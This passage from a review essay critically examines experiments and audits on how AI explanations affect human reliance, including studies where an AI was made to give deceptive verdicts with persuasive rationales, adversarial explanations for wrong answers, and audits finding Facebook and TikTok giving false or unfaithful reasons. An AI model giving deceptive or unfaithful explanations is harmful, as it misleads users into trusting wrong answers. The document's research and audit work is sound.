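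Each participant reviewed 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with text, and advice with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, but the same model produced all the advice, which was right 70% of the time. The text came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so it used their typical phrasing, including hedges.

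Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers split the explanations into a better and a worse half. A better-rated explanation could accompany wrong advice. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. In another, it correctly suggested that the patient had inhaled something into the lungs but explained it badly.

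Averaged over all the X-rays, the four conditions produced no significant differences in accuracy. The effects appeared only when the researchers separated the cases. An explanation tended to help when its quality matched that of the advice, meaning a good explanation of right advice or a poor explanation of wrong advice. It tended to harm when the two didn't match:

- Mismatched heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with advice alone (p < .05). For heat maps and text together the loss was 3.9 points (p = .06).
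- Matched heat maps and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone, although the researchers also give the gain as 4.3 points in another passage.
- Text alone showed neither pattern clearly. Even matched text left people slightly less accurate than advice alone.

Text explanations made people agree with the AI more often, 67.3% of the time against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. When the advice was wrong and the text was relatively correct, people were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. But when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, text did better than heat maps, because people accepted the advice anyway.

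Kayser and colleagues suggest that text may be persuasive because it sounds assertive or human. They didn't test this, since they treated tone as part of the text and never varied it. The bird experiment's result on wording was also weak, so the idea remains a guess.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not assign the quality of the explanations at random. It depended on what the model produced, and wrong advice usually came with worse explanations. The study handled this better than the bird experiment did. Its statistical model allows for some X-rays being harder than others, and it compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the advice for the same group of X-rays. However, the headline figures are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, and several are only just statistically significant, so the overall pattern is more believable than any single figure.

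In both the bird and X-ray experiments, "correct" explanations led people with some training to accept wrong advice, at least when the birders saw photographs. This happened even though the experiments defined "correct" differently. When the advice was wrong, a "correct" explanation described the wrong species in the bird experiment and reported true facts about the patient in the X-ray experiment.

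### Predicting the AI from its explanations

In the bird, puzzle, X-ray and building experiments, people saw the AI's answer, so they could do well by copying it or badly by distrusting it, whether or not they understood the AI. Baer and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work. They list three studies that directly manipulated correctness, on birds, buildings and puzzles, and note that all three measured how well people decided with the AI's help. Their own experiment uses forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and predict the AI's output. People who can do this better than chance have presumably learned something about how the AI decides.

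Each graph was a jagged random line with one added feature, either a peak, which put it in Class A, or a valley, which put it in Class B. The feature took up 15% of the graph's width and was hard to spot by eye because the rest of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heat map showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to see which way the line went in the highlighted stretch and work out that this decided the class. No real AI took part. The researchers fixed each graph's class when they created it, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight.

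The researchers made explanations less correct by sliding the highlight sideways. In the 70% group, 70% of the highlight covered the real feature and the other 30% covered the ordinary line next to it. Each participant stayed in one group throughout. Participants practised on 20 graphs, and were told the right class after each prediction. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, half of which they could expect to get right by guessing.

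| Correctness of the highlights | People | Average accuracy | Described the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% correct highlights than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower with 55%. At 85%, the estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are consistent with both a serious loss and no loss. Accuracy was almost the same at 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more.

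Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correct. They suggest that people can cope with a few errors, but that beyond the threshold the explanation stops being useful and further errors make little difference. Individual scores were split in a way that fits this account. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many others stayed near chance. With highlights that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The errors seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, instead of making everyone a little worse.

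The flat stretch at the bottom has a simpler explanation, though. People in the 70% group were already only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy could not have fallen another 10 points unless the 55% group did worse than chance. The lack of a further fall is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to errors. Above that floor, the two steps were similar in size, as the researchers point out: 6.6 points from 100% to 85% and 8.1 points from 85% to 70%. A steady decline that stopped near chance would produce much the same numbers as a threshold. Testing more levels between 100% and 70%, as they recommend, would help distinguish the two, and so would an easier task in which people started further above chance.

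The 70% and 85% figures would also be poor targets for designers, because they measure how far one highlight overlaps one feature, not the share of a system's explanations that were right. Baer and colleagues note that the scores developers give real explanation methods depend on which metric they choose. They cite an earlier study by Colin and colleagues in which people used several kinds of heat map to predict an AI's output. The methods with better correctness scores did not reliably help people more, but the methods also differed in how they looked, so that study can't isolate correctness either.

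The graph experiment had no group without highlights, so it doesn't show whether people in the 70% and 55% groups looked at the wrong part of the line and learned a false rule, or just had nothing useful to go on. The explanations would be misleading only in the first case.

### Who loses most

The bird experiment gives some support to the idea that incorrect explanations harm beginners most. Cabitza and colleagues report a similar result for puzzles, where irrelevant explanations did more harm to the quarter of students with the lowest scores than to the quarter with the highest (p = .04). But they sorted the students by accuracy and then compared the groups on accuracy. If they used the same puzzles for both, as they appear to have done, going wrong on the irrelevant explanations would itself have made a student more likely to land in the bottom quarter. Each quarter also had only five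 or six students.

Expertise doesn't protect people from every kind of misleading explanation. Experienced birders gave up more right answers when the photographs fitted the AI's wrong answer, while non-experts had few right answers to give up. A designer who tests explanations only on beginners would miss this effect. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited people between these two levels of expertise, so their results add little on this question.

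### Whether people notice

People often can't tell when an explanation is bad. In the puzzle experiment, students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and the ratings did not differ significantly between correct and irrelevant explanations (p = .086). Cabitza and colleagues take this as support for the idea that students didn't realise the explanations were bad, but the support is weak. With 22 students, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Confidence in an answer is also not the same as confidence in the explanation, and nobody asked the students whether the explanations made sense.

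The graph experiment has better evidence, because people rated their own understanding. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, respectively, although almost nobody in those groups could predict the AI's decisions or describe its rule. Ratings correlated with actual performance only when the highlights were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. So if developers ask users whether an explanation helped them understand, the answers will be least reliable for the worst explanations.

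Clinicians rated text as the most useful form of explanation, although it led them to accept the most wrong advice. They rated heat maps on their own as the least useful, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, when the two were equally accurate. They spent longer on X-rays with explanations (about 43 seconds with text, compared with 36 with advice alone), but the correctness of the explanation made no significant difference to the time. This suggests that incorrect explanations did not make them stop and think, which would probably have taken longer.

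Photographs of birds seem to be an exception. When they didn't fit the AI's answer, people of both skill levels followed its advice less, which suggests that they noticed the mismatch. Spitzer and colleagues plausibly suggest that a contradiction between pictures is easier to see than a subtle error in a sentence. In nine out of ten cases where the advice was right and the photographs were incorrect, the photographs showed more than one species.

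### Rejected advice or misunderstanding

Noticing a bad explanation helps only if bad explanations tend to come with bad advice. In the bird experiment, the researchers made wrong advice equally common with good and bad explanations, so people who distrusted the AI whenever the photographs looked wrong avoided some errors but missed about as many chances to be right. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice usually came with worse explanations, so some suspicion was reasonable.

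The advice in these puzzle cases was right, so every extra mistake came from a student who chose a different answer. This conflicts with Cabitza and colleagues' account that students were so satisfied with the explanations that they failed to check the advice and unsuspectingly followed a wrong suggestion. The mistakes do fit the researchers' other account, the XAI halo effect.

Discarding the advice may also have been reasonable. All seven correct explanations in that experiment came with right answers, while half of the 12 bad ones came with wrong answers, so a student who could tell correct explanations from bad ones had good grounds to doubt any answer with a bad explanation. Discarding the advice did lower accuracy on the six right answers with bad explanations, but it might also have helped students catch some of the six wrong answers, which the reported comparison leaves out.

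So where people could see the advice, most of the measurable harm from a bad explanation of right advice came from people rejecting the advice. The graph experiment is the only one of the four that measured understanding directly, and it found a large loss when the highlights were well off target. No experiment has yet connected the effect on understanding with the effect on decisions. The bird experiment recorded people's first answers but didn't test what they had learned by the end, while the building experiment tested what they had learned but didn't record their first answers. To find out whether people who accept right advice for a wrong reason go on to make worse decisions, researchers would need to take both measurements with the same people, and to show the same cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

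## Experiments with wrong advice and a convincing explanation

A convincing explanation may lead people to accept wrong advice. Researchers have tested this with product reviews, news headlines, exam problems and entries for an innovation prize.

### Explanations on top of a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues reexamined eight earlier experimental results that seemed to show that explanations helped. People had done better with an AI that explained itself than on their own, but as far as the researchers could tell, the AI would have done better still without them. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone scored 87%. When copying the AI is the best strategy, explanations will look helpful if they simply make people copy it more often.

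The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The 1,626 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually words highlighted by LIME. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer, and made up a plausible one when the answer was wrong.

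Showing people the AI's answer and its confidence score was enough for them to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. On beer reviews, they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, and it made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. The earlier trade-off, a gain when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong, appeared on beer reviews and logic questions.

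With book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books for themselves. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to discount the AI. The result could also be due to chance. The AI got only eight of 50 reviews wrong in each review task and seven of 20 questions wrong in the logic task, so a couple of unusual reviews could change the direction of the result.

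The researchers also tried showing evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. In one version, the evidence for the second choice appeared only when the AI's confidence was relatively low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but doubting the AI's answer didn't necessarily lead them to the right one, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants still liked the most polished version, in which a person had picked out the evidence. Among those judging beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful in that version, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score.

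### False verdicts on news headlines

The AI in those experiments made its own mistakes, except in the arguments written for the logic questions. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately made an AI give false verdicts. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half the participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw a rationale. Roughly half the verdicts each person saw were deceptive. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

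In its published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) bases its results for news headlines on 11,780 ratings from 589 people. Of those people, 300 saw rationales and 289 saw only labels. The preprint reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people and describes them as ratings of news headlines, but about half of those people rated trivia statements.

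The effects below are regression coefficients, which correspond to points on the five-point scale.

| | False headline that the AI called true | True headline that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the false label alone | +0.71 (p < .0001) | −1.72 (p < .0001) |
| Further effect of a deceptive rationale | +0.32 (p = .009) | −0.72 (p = .0001) |

Most of the effect came from the label alone. Adding a rationale increased the label's effect by somewhat less than half for both kinds of headline. The table also shows that wrong advice lowered belief in true headlines much more than it raised belief in false ones.

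Danry and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, which gave the paper its title, though they had not registered it in advance. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest that false explanations may be more novel or more emotional. But the difference may simply reflect the measure, which was the size of the change in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true" but three points towards "definitely false". If most people started out leaning the right way, deceptive advice had more room to move them.

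#### The role of logic

Some of the rationales only seemed to support their verdicts. The researchers called a rationale logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. It would be invalid, for example, to argue that a headline about a news channel's plan to expand is true because the channel supports a politician and has hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true even if the headline were false. In the terms used earlier, an invalid rationale is a mildly incoherent explanation.

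People believed false headlines significantly less when the rationale was invalid than when it was valid (coefficient −0.35, p = .02), and the researchers found no sign that invalid rationales added to the effect of the label. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference (p = .13). Invalid rationales could apparently make people doubt true headlines, but not believe false ones.

Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them, but nobody in the experiment was taught logic, so it doesn't test this. The closest evidence suggests otherwise. People who did better on a short test of whether they question their first, intuitive answer were not significantly better at resisting deceptive verdicts, with or without a rationale. Checking the logic of an argument also wouldn't reveal a problem if the argument was valid but its premises were false.

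People who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive rationale (p = .02). The researchers suggest overconfidence as the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the rationale may have made some of them feel better informed.

#### Doubts about the materials and the statistics

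The analysis treats all 11,780 ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them and there were only 28 headlines. Ratings by the same person, or of the same headline, tend to be similar, so the true p-values are probably larger than the reported ones. The effect on true headlines (p = .0001) would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this, but the results with p = .009 and p = .02 are less certain to.

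An example in the preprint also raises a question about the trivia statements. The preprint lists the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and marks an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the "deceptive" explanation is correct. This doesn't affect the results for headlines, but it is a good reason to rely on them rather than on the trivia results.

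### Exam problems that people could not check

Someone reading a headline may already know something about the story, so Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for a task on which people would have little except the explanation to go on. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, because the graduates would know the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems.

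Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a reasoning trace, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw a one-sided rationale, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct.
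- The third saw the full reasoning trace.
- The fourth saw a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial assistants show.
- The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
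| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the problems were as hard to check as the researchers intended. People accepted wrong answers most often (58%) when they saw a one-sided rationale, and least often (47%) when they saw arguments for and against.

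#### A measure that contradicts the abstract

The abstract describes reasoning traces and one-sided rationales as "persuasive but not informative", and the introduction says that they significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. The last column shows the opposite, with the highest false trust in the answer-only group.

The reason is the formula. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, it works out as follows for the first two groups:

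Answer only: 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3%

One-sided rationale: 58.0 ÷ (58.0 + 74.0) = 43.9%

With the one-sided rationale, people accepted more wrong answers but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. The proportion of wrong answers that people accepted is a better measure of how often an explanation leads them into error. That proportion was 3.8 percentage points higher with the one-sided rationale than with no explanation, and the reasoning trace made no difference to it.

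In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge the answer-only group's high score and attribute it to people's limited knowledge. That explains why the group did badly, but it doesn't support the claim that explanations made things worse. The one-sided rationale raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, compared with the answer alone. If those numbers are accurate, the rationale was somewhat informative as well as persuasive.

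The paper's claim for two-sided arguments is also too strong. It describes them as the only format with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. People who saw the summary of the reasoning trace also did both, by smaller margins. The reasoning trace itself helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did, with a gap of 21 points between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

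#### How much the differences can bear

Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7.3-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation is about seven judgements, and the 3.8-point disadvantage of the one-sided rationale is about four. Even if every judgement were independent, a comparison between groups of this size would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The main text reports no significance tests. In the largest difference from the answer-only group, people who saw a trace accepted right answers 14.6 points more often, which is about the smallest difference an experiment of this size could detect.

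The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but the AI was right 90% of the time. The share of correct judgements would then be

0.90 × 75.0 + 0.10 × 46.0 = 72.1% with a reasoning trace, and

0.90 × 67.7 + 0.10 × 53.1 = 66.2% with arguments for and against.

The two formats tied in the experiment only because half of the answers were wrong. These figures show that presenting an argument against every answer leads people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. They are not predictions, because people would presumably trust an AI more if they noticed that it was usually right.

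Other evidence on two-sided arguments is mixed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites an earlier fact-checking experiment in which showing people evidence for and against a claim reduced their over-reliance on a language model's wrong verdicts. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, highlighting evidence for both answers did not significantly change overall accuracy. Two-sided arguments look promising for systems that are often wrong, and a larger trial would be worth funding.

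#### What people found helpful

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided rationales helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The ratings should have been the other way round, because a second model wrote the rationales after the first had answered.

People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but more of their judgements were correct when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Palod and colleagues point out that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may have served as a warning. If so, a developer who makes the traces more readable could remove a useful signal. The numbers are small, though, and people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

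### Explanations written to keep people's trust

An attacker who controls the explanation could try to make people trust a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) call this an adversarial explanation. They asked 205 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted 40 answers to questions from a range of academic subjects. Ten answers were right and had ordinary explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had adversarial ones.

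Participants rated their trust in each answer and gave their main reason for the rating. In about 65% of cases the reason was the explanation, and average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. The "nearly identical trust" reported in the abstract describes these ratings but not the full data, in which people trusted right answers more by about 0.37 points. The gap was much wider when people said they were relying on their own knowledge, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

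The difficulty of the question mattered more than the overall average suggests. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers an average of 3.69 and right answers 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points (p = .009). The subject mattered too:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
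| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

The medical result is worrying because patients often cannot check what they read. But the questions differed from subject to subject, and the wrong answers in medicine may have been harder to spot.

There are two larger problems. Every answer came with an explanation, so nobody can say how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one. And participants only rated their trust, without making a decision.

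*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi et al., 2024) tested how explanations affect trust in an unreliable system, using a task on which people could hardly judge the system's performance. Some participants saw only the system's predictions, while others also saw potentially misleading explanations. Those who saw explanations reported more trust and changed their own answers to match the system's significantly more often. Together with the results on hard questions, this suggests that a convincing explanation has the most influence when people have nothing to check it against.

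### The study behind a press report

In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (September 2026) reported on research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, and wrote that explanations may lead people to worse decisions than recommendations alone. The number of participants and the setting in the article match those of an experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025).

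Unlike most of these studies, it was a field experiment. The 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that looks for ideas with social benefits. One group worked alone, a second saw pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and a third saw the recommendations with a written rationale. The three groups produced 3,002 evaluations in total. The press report calls all 228 "experienced evaluators", but in a seminar abstract Lane describes 72 of them as experts and the other 156 as community screeners.

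An earlier abstract, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), gives more specific results. Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. Rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could measure. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion and intuition, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded the same way.

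The conference paper changed "advantage" in the title to "paradox". According to the version of the paper that Wright quotes, recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators were especially likely to follow a rationale for rejecting an entry, so they turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

The panel's verdict is the only standard for a right decision here, and it is debatable because experts disagree about early-stage ideas and nobody yet knows which entries will succeed. An evaluator who rejected an idea the panel liked may have been right. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that rationales make people follow an AI on matters of judgement, but weaker evidence that this made their decisions worse.

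Wright sums up the mechanism by saying that people stop checking, but the findings in the earlier abstract are more mixed. The researchers tracked evaluators' mouse movements and found that when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who engaged more with the recommendation overruled it more often, especially when they had a rationale to read. So a rationale may help people who examine it closely on a point they can verify, even if it makes others less careful.

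In another large experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by narratives of varying persuasiveness. It similarly found that the narratives made people rely on the AI somewhat more but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions at any level of persuasiveness. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives could make decisions worse, which the researchers say needs further study.

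### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI told participants which exit a maze led to, and sometimes showed the route to explain its answer. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people who saw the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer.

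An explanation makes a large maze easier because following a drawn route takes seconds, while finding one takes a long time. If the exit is wrong, the route has to cross a wall somewhere. A drawn route saves little effort when the maze is easy, and people have less reason to bother with an explanation that is hard to follow.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a choice between costs and benefits. In a simplified form, a person will check the advice when

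p × b > c,

where p is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is wrong, b is what they would gain by catching an error, and c is the effort of checking. The drawn route lowers c, so people check more. A persuasive rationale lowers p without making checking any easier, so people check less. The researchers also found that paying people more, which raises b, affected over-reliance.

The same formula helps to explain why participants found the exam problems so difficult. A correct judgement paid 25 cents, and because half of the answers were right, a guess was worth 12.5 cents on average. Solving the problem properly would have earned only another 12.5 cents, and few people would work through university entrance physics for that amount.

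Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. A faithful description of how the AI reasoned is not enough. Faithfulness isn't strictly necessary either, because anyone can check a route through a maze without knowing how the AI found it. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, and that this is why explanations so rarely help.

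Several of the results above fit this theory. Invalid arguments for false headlines did not persuade people, and a reader can notice a gap in an argument without knowing the facts. In the prize competition, rationales swayed people on subjective criteria, where there was nothing to verify, but not on measurable ones. On easy questions, people marked down wrong answers despite the adversarial explanations, although they were probably relying on their own knowledge rather than on the text.

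The logic questions fit the theory less well. They required no special knowledge, so a careful reader could in principle have checked the arguments that the researchers wrote for the wrong answers, yet those arguments still lowered accuracy. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that checking took too much effort, since a typical question needed about a minute. But that reply shows a weakness in the theory, because no result could count against it if "verifiable" just means that people did verify. In the maze experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by varying the difficulty of the task and the explanation themselves. Someone would need to do the same with written rationales, which are much harder to grade for difficulty than mazes.

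The argument implies that designers should ask what a user could check, and how quickly, before asking how clear or complete an explanation is. A line through a maze is unusually easy to check. A medical or legal rationale may contain a dozen claims, each taking longer to check than the question took to ask, although links to sources or visible contradictions can make checking faster.

### What the averages hide

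*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no AI at all, but that explanations had no significant effect compared with AI advice alone. The second comparison is the relevant one here, because the first mostly shows the value of the advice. Since a meta-analysis pools many experiments, its results are less vulnerable to a small sample or an odd set of questions.

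In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled a larger collection of 370 effects from 106 experiments and found a compatible result. On average, people working with an AI did slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

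These averages make it unlikely that explanations generally cause large losses or gains in team accuracy. The individual experiments are consistent with this: accuracy was 89% against 88% on beer reviews, and it did not change substantially with persuasive narratives. But an average can hide a trade-off like the one in the earlier worked example, where explanations changed the kind of mistake people made without changing their accuracy. That change would matter a great deal in a clinic that can tolerate some unnecessary tests but not a missed cancer.

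## Audits of explanations in consumer products

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote, chose or graded the explanations themselves. The results show how people respond to wrong explanations, but not whether real products produce them. To find that out, auditors have to test systems whose internal workings they cannot inspect.

### How an outsider can show that a reason is false

An auditor can test a reason if it is about something the auditor controls or can look up. An auditor who buys an ad knows which people they asked the platform to reach, and can compare this with the reason the platform gives those people for showing them the ad. An auditor who sets up a new account knows everything the account has done. If the account has never posted a comment, and the app gives "you commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending a video, the reason is false however the recommendation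 algorithm works. When an AI assistant cites a web page, the auditor can read the page.

These tests can show that an explanation is wrong, but they can't show that it is faithful. For example, an app may say it recommended a video because the user commented on similar ones. The user may have made those comments even though the app picked the video because it was popular. Outside audits therefore tend to undercount unfaithful explanations.

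### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

By 2018, Facebook users could click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an ad. The explanation usually had two parts. The first gave a definite reason, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons" and listed details such as the person's age and location.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked these reasons by becoming advertisers. They recruited 35 volunteers, mostly through colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension, which recorded 26,173 ads and their explanations. The researchers then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at the volunteers, using harmless ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice. Facebook decides by auction who sees which ad, so the researchers bid about three times Facebook's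 suggested amount in most campaigns. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and these produced 254 explanations.

Facebook never showed more than one of the attributes the researchers had selected. When they targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, for example, the explanation mentioned only instant messaging. Andreou and colleagues found that Facebook chose which attribute to show based on its type and how many users had it, favouring the most common. The most common attribute is usually the least informative, because a trait that 90% of users share does little to explain why an ad reached a particular person.

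It also lets advertisers hide what they are doing. In an article on Stuff, a South African website, the research team imagines an advertiser who wants to reach people earning less than $20,000 a year. The advertiser adds a second condition, that the person is "interested in Facebook". So many people meet this condition that the audience hardly changes, but the explanation would probably mention the interest and leave out the income. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before they run.

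The explanations also left out attributes supplied by data brokers and named the broker instead. These companies collect information about people from sources such as public records and shops. They supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that advertisers could use in the United States, including income and home ownership.

Besides these omissions, the researchers found that the explanations included a reason that did not apply. When they ran campaigns without choosing a location, the explanations still listed location as a possible reason every time. Andreou and colleagues call this "misleading" rather than "incorrect", because Facebook said only that location *may* have been a reason. In the terms used earlier, the explanation is unfaithful, since location played no part in what the advertiser had asked for. The audit does not show whether the explanation misled anyone, because it recorded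 what Facebook told the volunteers, not what they believed afterwards.

The volunteers were not typical Facebook users, and only 14 of them saw the researchers' ads. Andreou and colleagues reply that a single example is enough to prove that the explanations can fail. They are right, but the audit can't show how often ordinary users saw a false reason. Even a complete list of attributes would have explained only the advertiser's choices, not how one ad beat the others in Facebook's auction.

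### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok picks most of what its users watch, and has started to explain individual recommendations in response to new transparency rules. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested these explanations with sockpuppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Some accounts only watched videos, while others also liked them, shared them or followed their creators. The researchers then compared each explanation with what the account had done and with information about the video.

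TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country, so the false reason appeared with at least one other reason that may have been true.

The 34% comes from an account that the researchers chose because it made the falsehood visible. Many real users do comment, so the same sentence would often be true of them, whether or not their comments influenced the recommendation. An auditor looking at their accounts could not tell whether the comments had any influence.

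Results like this can go out of date quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier sockpuppet studies of what drives TikTok's recommendations. This took about nine person-months because both the site and its videos had changed. Their results differed substantially from those of three years before, and they conclude that one-off audits often hold only in the short term. They took some of their measures from Mousavi and colleagues' audit, but they tested the recommendations, not the reasons TikTok gives for them. The 34% is best read as a finding about TikTok at the time of the audit.

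Mosnar and colleagues also requested TikTok's records of their accounts under European data protection law. The records suggested that TikTok's algorithm may not have used some of the bots' likes and follows. This is a problem for any audit that relies on actions the bots did take. If TikTok explains a recommendation by saying that the bot liked similar videos, and it did, the auditor would mark the explanation as plausible even though the algorithm may never have used those likes. The finding about comments doesn't have this weakness, because TikTok cannot have used a comment that the account never made.

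### Sources that AI assistants cite

AI assistants often give links to web pages along with their answers. A link is a kind of explanation, because it offers the page as a reason to believe the answer. The explanation is factually incorrect if the page doesn't exist, incoherent if the page doesn't support the answer, and unfaithful if the assistant produced the answer some other way and attached a suitable page afterwards. Auditors can check whether a page exists and what is on it, but they can't see whether the assistant used it.

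#### Answers about the news

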